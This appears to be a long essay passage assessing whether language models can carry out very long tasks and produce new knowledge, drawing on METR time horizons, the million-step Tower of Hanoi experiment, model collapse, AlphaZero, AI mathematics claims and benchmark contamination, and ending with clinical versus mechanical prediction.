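Over 1,023 moves, this gives a success rate of about 74 percent with three tries per move and about 99 percent with five, compared with one in 29,000 without voting. Voting takes three or five times as much work but makes success more than 20,000 times as likely.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this idea to a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers split the task so that each call to a language model produced one move. They repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of the others, and discarded replies that showed signs of confusion. The system completed the task without an error. Most of the cost came from the first three votes on each move, because few moves needed more.

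A little probability theory explains why so few votes were enough. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer is the first to lead by $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

If each vote is right 99 percent of the time, a system that requires a lead of three votes would complete the million moves about a third of the time, and one that requires a lead of four would complete them 99 percent of the time. So the number of votes per move has to grow only very slowly with the length of the task.

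The experiment refutes the claim that no system built from language models can carry out a very long chain of steps. The researchers changed only how they used the model, not the model itself, though LeCun might answer that this still counts as the change of design he had said would be needed. A better reply is that the researchers did the hard part themselves, because they knew how to divide the task into moves and told the model the rule for choosing the next one. Nobody can divide a legal dispute or a research project into a million small questions that each have one right answer.

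### When errors are not independent

Voting only works if the tries fail independently. Suppose the model makes the same mistake on every try for an average of one move in a thousand. More votes would only confirm the mistake, and the model would solve the ten-disk puzzle at most 36 percent of the time. In the million-step experiment, a few moves needed far more votes than the rest, which the researchers treated as a possible sign of correlated errors. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the problem.

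Errors can also cause further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and told them turn by turn which numbers to add to a running total. The models had the plan and the facts, so they could fail only in carrying out the steps. Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the conversation grew longer.

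To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with false ones. The more false answers the conversation contained, the more mistakes a model made on later turns. A plausible explanation is that training rewards a model for continuing a text in the same manner, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Making the models larger did not remove the effect. For ordinary models, the compounding formula can therefore overestimate their success, because $p$ falls after a mistake.

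Models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer did not show this weakness, apparently because they worked out each sum afresh. They also completed far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, while large models without a chain of thought failed after a handful. The million-step system avoided the problem by giving each call the current position without the history of earlier mistakes.

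### How long a task can models complete?

Most work is unlike adding numbers or moving disks. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures how models do on longer and more varied tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and computer security. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its method, in which METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon usually works for much less than two hours itself.

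In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
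| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 89 days from 2024 on. METR later corrected a modelling mistake that affected the recent figures. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

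### Half the time and four times in five

A machine that succeeds at half its tasks is of limited use if nobody can tell which ones it got right. Horizons measured at 80 percent success are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform*, by the forum user tdo (2025), cites METR's report that GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, while others report closer to three.

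These figures allow a rough test of LeCun's argument. If a model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, its 80 percent horizon would be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 32 percent, of its 50 percent horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, well above the actual 25. Errors compounding at a constant rate therefore don't account for the gap between the two horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that GPT-5 failed mainly because some tasks were beyond it, and much less because of bad luck along the way. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were like a coin toss, it would succeed six times in a row on only one task in 64. This is encouraging for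 the tasks GPT-5 can do, but more attempts would rarely help with the others.

Some work needs much higher reliability than 80 percent. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The compounding formula implies a 99 percent horizon 1/69 as long as the 50 percent horizon, or about 14 minutes for a model whose 50 percent horizon is 16 hours. The gap for GPT-5 suggests the real figure would be even lower.

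### How far to trust the measurements

METR's estimates are weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, the results can't fix the upper end of its curve, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models had nearly exhausted the expanded set.

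Two outsiders have reanalysed the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. METR ignores people's failed attempts, and including them raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

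Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal ratios in the time humans take to do tasks mean equal gains in AI ability. He finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive and the recent part more so.

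The choice of tasks matters more than the statistics. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a program can score every answer, no task involves dealing with other agents, and very few tasks carry a severe penalty for a mistake. The last difference matters for compounding errors, because a programmer whose code fails a test can try again, but a surgeon or a negotiator often cannot. METR's results show that models can complete long tasks when they can recover from their errors, but the results are poor evidence about tasks where one error is final.

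Witkin goes too far in dismissing the results. METR doesn't claim that its tasks represent all work, and it compares the people it times to new employees or freelancers who don't yet know the project. It also excludes tasks that split trivially into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. That makes its long tasks more demanding than moving a tall tower of disks, where every move is simple once you know the position and the rule.

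### Real work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well their models do the companies' own research work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in March 2026, and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

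If errors compounded, the success rate would fall more steeply with task length than it does. If 46 percent of tasks succeed at one length, only about $0.46^2$, or 21 percent, should succeed at twice that length, but OpenAI reports 35 percent. For March, the same calculation gives about 5 percent, but the agents achieved 13 percent. Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so they may choose long ones they expect to go well. Even so, what a task involves seems to matter at least as much as how many steps it takes.

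Naam uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. By his calculation, models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure is already adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 to 41 times higher. Part of the difference is that METR times people new to the project, and METR thought an expert might be up to ten times faster. If experts are ten times faster, a gap of three or four times remains, which is plausible for work messier than a test.

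Naam also finds that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than in forecasts based on METR's trend. His figures are good evidence that the graph does not measure how much office work a model can take over. They are weaker evidence of a lasting limit, since OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months.

In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), having added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new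 tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are short compared with a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but no program can check the answers, so neither the model nor its trainers can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one.

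## Going beyond the training data

A model that designs useless tests may only need more practice. Some sceptics argue that the problem is deeper, because a trained system can only rearrange what people gave it and so must fail when a task calls for something new.

Sceptics often appeal to Ada Lovelace, who wrote that the Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was writing about a machine whose every operation somebody had planned. Even so, she expected it to help people make discoveries, because arranging mathematics to suit the engine would give them new insight into the subject. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, which proves little, since anyone can fail to foresee the results of their own instructions. He argued more convincingly that people's original work may also grow out of what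 they were taught. Sceptics therefore have to name a kind of novelty that people achieve and trained machines cannot.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and explanation

Suppose a learner has a table of how long stones take to fall from heights between 1 and 20 metres. Working out the time for 12 metres is interpolation, because 12 is within that range, while doing so for 80 metres is extrapolation, because 80 is outside it. A learner that draws a straight line through the shortest and longest times in the table is off by about 0.2 seconds at 12 metres, but by almost 3 seconds at 80, where the stone takes about 4 seconds to fall if we ignore air resistance. A learner that has learned that the time grows with the square root of the height gets both right.

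A new explanation can go beyond the data. Newton's theory that all masses attract one another explains both the times in the table and the Moon's orbit. Given the Moon's mass and size, it also implies that a stone dropped there takes about two and a half times as long to fall as on Earth. Fitting a curve to the numbers in the table could not give that result. The network that predicted simulated orbits could interpolate, but it had not learned Newton's law of gravity.

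The common claim that neural networks only interpolate is false in the strict geometrical sense. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun showed that a new image almost never lies between a network's training images, because images have so many dimensions. The more interesting claim is that trained machines cannot produce new explanations.

### Believing against the evidence

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, defend that claim with a thought experiment. They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything people had written by then. Nearly all its training texts would put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so it would describe Galileo as deluded. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe.

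Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly, because no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds. Lord Kelvin agreed that it was impossible. Otto Lilienthal died testing a glider in 1896. In 1903, weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. Wilbur Wright had written in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Felin and Holweg call such a gap between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry. The belief led the brothers to divide the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and to build a wind tunnel that produced data nobody had. The argument can be put like this:

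1. A language model's answers reflect how often its training texts make a claim.
2. New knowledge often begins with a belief that the existing evidence does not support.
3. People can hold such a belief, build a causal theory around it and run experiments to get the missing evidence.
4. A language model can do none of this, so it produces new knowledge only by fluke.

The first premise is doubtful even for a model trained only on text. Most sums of two eight-digit numbers have never been written down, so a model that adds them correctly is not repeating the most frequent answer. Reinforcement learning weakens the premise further, because it rewards the correct answer even if most people would have given a different one.

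The history of flight also supports the argument less than it seems to. The Wrights took the data seriously. They studied Lilienthal's measurements and found through their own experiments that his figures for lift were too high. They did reject LeConte's inference, but it was a bad one, because the weight of birds is weak evidence about a machine with an engine. Felin and Holweg concede that they chose an example that turned out well, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines were as stubborn as the Wrights. The brothers' advantage was that they ran good tests, and the argument gives no reason why a program could not propose or run tests.

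Felin and Holweg's argument about causes is stronger. A model trained only on text can learn which things occur together, but someone has to intervene to find out which causes which. However, texts also report the results of interventions, and a program connected to a laboratory or a computer can carry out its own. Felin and Holweg say they are comparing people with the AI of their time, and that future systems might replicate the kind of reasoning they describe.

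### Models trained on their own output

Felin and Holweg also cite model collapse as evidence. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new set of texts, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. The output got steadily worse. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

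When models train on the output of earlier models, rare features of the data disappear first. Suppose an expression occurs in one sentence in a thousand, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences generated by the previous one. The chance that none of those sentences contains the expression is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. A model trained without the expression is unlikely to produce it again.

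The damage depends on throwing the original data away. Shumailov's models deteriorated only slightly when a tenth of the original text stayed in the training set. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it, and their models did not collapse. They also proved a result for a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If $E$ is the error of the first model, the error of the $n$th is

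$$nE \ \text{ if new data replace the old,}\qquad \text{at most } \tfrac{\pi^2}{6}E\approx1.64E \ \text{ if data accumulate}$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large in the first case and less than twice as large in the second. Companies that add generated text to human-written text are closer to the second case.

Keeping the old data prevents a loss but adds nothing. A model that writes a million more sentences about jackrabbits learns nothing new about them. To improve on its training data, a system needs new information from somewhere else.

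### Learning from the rules of a game

AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. It started with only the rules and a network with random settings. Before each move, it used the network to search possible continuations, which led to better moves than the network's first guess. It played whole games against itself this way, and the rules determined who had won. Training then brought the network's first guesses closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its forecasts of who would win closer to the actual results, which made the next search better.

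After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a leading conventional program. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human games. Four top grandmasters who studied examples of these ideas became better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

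AlphaZero and Shumailov's models both learned from their own output, but AlphaZero could also use the results of its games to learn which moves had worked. Finding a good move can be a discovery even though the move was already implicit in the rules, just as proving a theorem is a discovery even though the theorem was implicit in its axioms.

AlphaZero therefore refutes the general claim that a trained system cannot exceed what people gave it, but it doesn't show how far the method extends. A computer can finish millions of games in a day and score each one without error. Proof checkers and software tests provide similar automatic feedback in mathematics and programming. But a trial of a new drug takes years, and no program can score a theory of history.

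### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Companies apply the same principle to language models when they reward answers that a program has confirmed to be correct. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new. To test this, they count a problem as solved if the model gets it right at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance ($1-0.99^{256}$) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. A large $k$ therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt usually misses.

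Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do, and narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

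Both results can hold at once. Suppose the original model solves each of 100 problems 10 percent of the time, and training produces a model that always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. The average score on one attempt rises from 10 problems to 60. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model solves practically all 100, while the trained one still solves 60.

Later work has qualified this conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. In AIME, a mathematics competition often used in this research, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses have a 23 percent chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead even at large $k$. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer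 on a wider mix of problems, and it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed however often it tried. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in succession. It then handled longer combinations than it had practised.

The last experiment shows that recombination can produce a new ability, and people acquire many of their abilities the same way. Short training runs on familiar problems may well do little more than Yue describes.

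The number of attempts allowed also matters. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained one would eventually write any proof. That would not mean it could already do mathematics. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in two, the trained model can regularly solve a problem that the original would almost certainly fail to solve in 256 attempts.

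### Games without instructions

Felin and Holweg mention ARC-AGI-1, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to keep models from passing by memory. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent by July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and loses marks for using more actions than people need. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model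 scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing what the model keeps in view.

The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. The higher one suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of a long game. The games in the scored set are not public, so the model cannot have memorised their solutions. It may have practised on similar games after the test came out, as human players have practised on other video games. The scores are good evidence that models can work out unfamiliar rules by experiment, at least in small worlds that respond immediately.

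### Answers that nobody knew

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to many of its answers, but Epoch withheld some. Astra missed about one problem in 43, so it must also have solved nearly all the problems whose answers were withheld.

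Unsolved problems make a cleaner test, because an answer that doesn't exist can't be in the training data. But someone has to check that the problem is really unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions that the person who maintains the list of Erdős problems didn't know about. This literature search was useful, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself.

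In February 2026, researchers gave AI ten new problems to solve in a week. Reporting on the test in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. But three months later, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, one of the company's models disproved a conjecture of Erdős. He had conjectured that, among $n$ points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than $n$.

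On 8 September OpenAI published an unreleased model's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Howlett reports in a later article that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, so there was about one group for every 11 problems. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

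### How much has anyone checked?

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The computer does not check whether the Lean version matches the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an invalid proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x\ge-1$, which wrongly factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof of the same theorem, so the successful translation was no evidence that the original proof was sound.

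Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Although a computer has checked the result, people still have to check the 166-page paper meant to explain it.

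The October manuscripts are more mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. Anyone can rerun that code, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two others, and that the company revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

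OpenAI's bigger claims vary just as much:

- The company says it has proved the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, in a special case. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, describes the proof as unchecked and hard to understand.
- On 26 October it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in a small space, in every dimension. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says that experts could begin examining both, because the company had released the model's output.
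- It said at the same time that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. A committee of five physicists at first kept the 1,147 pages private. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post written after their release, complains that the committee's assessments mainly check the Lean code against the written claims, and denies that the work solves half of the Millennium problem.

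72news.ru also reports that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, and that researchers had since verified it. This would be the most famous result of all, but a second-hand news report is not enough to establish it.

### Is it new?

Even a few correct results among these would refute the claim that a language model can only repeat its sources. Several also contradict the view that a model echoes the consensus. The Erdős conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis were both widely believed, and Infobae reports that some answers in the October manuscripts went against what experts expected. If the disproofs are sound, a model has done what Felin and Holweg thought only people could do.

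Critics reply that the models build on human work. One of OpenAI's results concerns the soficity problem, the question of whether permutations of finite sets can approximate every group, a kind of algebraic structure. A mathematician told Scientific American that two recent papers by people had already made progress on the problem. But Andreas Thom, a co-author of one of them, called the AI's solution "creative and at the same time elementary". The Wrights also built on Lilienthal's work, and if building on earlier work ruled out originality, almost nothing in science would be original.

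This complaint is sharper in the case of the Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematicians had been getting close to solving the problem, and two of them, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. If the allegation is true, the model contributed less than it seems to have, although it still had to finish the proof.

Felin and Holweg could still argue that machines cannot pose problems, an ability they rank above solving them. The evidence to settle this is missing. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions in the October manuscripts, and suggest that the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

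They could also point out that a proof can settle a question without explaining much. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, so it may contain an explanation that is just badly written. But while machines have produced many new answers in mathematics, they have so far produced nothing comparable to Newton's theory, which people could immediately use to explain things they had not been asking about.

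### Research that no program can check

Outside mathematics the results are weaker. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

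Two cases are very few, and authors may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. But because the questions were unpublished, this is a good test of work without a known answer, and the engineering was evidently not the obstacle. The outcome fits METR's finding that models did worse at judgement than at coding. It also fits the fact that these agents, unlike AlphaZero, had no easy and reliable way to tell whether an idea was any good.

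### Contaminated and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith think that high scores mostly reflect bad tests. One way a test can be bad is benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. They have a good example in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

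Contamination makes models look better than they are, while tests that reject correct solutions make them look worse. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, have such faulty tests. If no program could pass those tests honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. A much higher score would be suspicious, because the model would have to know what a faulty test required without being told.

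Other evidence suggests that contamination inflates scores considerably. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private commercial code, leading models scored only about 23 percent when it came out. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination alone does not explain the lower scores. They cite a study in which researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and models could fill it in, which is hard to do without having seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all circumstances.

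Companies can also inflate a score without any leak. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, some companies privately tested many versions and published only the best result.

So a high score on a public test of knowledge or programming is weak evidence that a model can handle new problems. But memorisation cannot explain the success of AlphaZero, which had no human games to memorise, or a Lean proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. It explains little of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5 to 62.7 percent, because the scored games were private, though practice on similar games may have helped. Nor can it explain the failures in the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, since leaked answers would have made the agents look better.

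The equivalent worry about the October manuscripts is that OpenAI selected which results to publish and that the model had undisclosed help. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat this as unverified until the company releases the model and other people can replicate the results. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

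## Expert judgement against formulas and programs

Some critics think no computer can exercise judgement, and by judgement they mean more than the skills METR measured, which were designing tests and scoring philosophical arguments.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding from choosing. According to SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short account of the book, he thought deciding is a computation that someone could program, while choosing comes from judgement, which also takes in non-mathematical things such as emotions.

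"Computers can make judicial decisions", Weizenbaum wrote in a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, but he thought nobody ought to give them such tasks. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes a similar remark, that only humans ought to attempt some acts of thought, however intelligent machines become. His argument is about which tasks people should hand over to machines, so it sets no limit on how well machines could do those tasks.

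The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith claimed in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that all existing and planned kinds of AI can only reckon, not judge. *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of his talk on the same theme, defines "reckoning" as the calculative kind of rationality that computers excel at. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* describes judgement as dispassionate thought, guided by ethical commitments, that leads to action appropriate to the situation. Smith believes that people need judgement to act well in uncertain and poorly defined circumstances.

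Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that this conception of judgement is highly idealised and doesn't settle when people should use AI. The alternative to a program is seldom a person of perfect judgement, and more often a busy professional with a full waiting room.

### Predicting, choosing and deciding what matters

A judge at a bail hearing predicts whether the defendant will commit a crime or miss the trial if released. To choose between release and detention, she must also decide how bad such misconduct would be compared with locking up someone who has not been convicted.

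Suppose $p$ is the probability of misconduct, $c$ the harm it would do and $d$ the harm of detention. Detention is then the better choice if $pc>d$, or

$$p>\frac{d}{c}$$

Someone who thinks misconduct is five times as bad as detention should detain defendants whose risk of misconduct is above 20 percent. If they think it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 5 percent. A program can estimate the risk from past cases, and once it is given how bad misconduct is relative to detention, the choice is arithmetic. But court records cannot show what that ratio ought to be, so two judges may agree on every defendant's risk and still disagree about whom to release.

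McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) reports that adding a recommendation to a program's risk prediction changed judges' bail decisions even when the prediction stayed the same. To produce a recommendation, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. Bail is also a relatively simple case. *Racial bias in bail decisions* contrasts it with sentencing, where judges must balance several aims that are hard to measure, such as retribution and mercy.

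### Clinical and mechanical prediction

For about a century, psychologists have compared people with formulas at the first of these tasks, prediction. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* distinguishes clinical from mechanical prediction. In clinical prediction, a person considers the facts informally, perhaps with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction.

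The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the oldest, from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as whether a man had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable fact. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

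Burgess also compared his method's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 cases. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to the terms of his parole, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, and Burgess's count was right 86 percent of the time. When they expected a violation, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, and the count 51 percent. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", but the count made a prediction for every man.

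Two later reviews put many such comparisons together, one by Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), and one by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006). Recht gives their results:

| Review | Comparisons | Formula clearly better | About equal | Expert clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

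In the first review, "clearly better" means more accurate by at least about five percentage points. Other analyses of the same studies found formulas clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of them. On average, formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. So experts did about as well as formulas in roughly half the studies, but a formula is much cheaper than an expert even when it is only as accurate.

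The psychologist Robyn Dawes distinguished proper linear models, whose weights a statistician has chosen to give the best predictions, from improper ones, whose weights are set some other way. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he reported that even improper models beat experts at predicting a number from other numbers, and that giving every factor the same weight works well.

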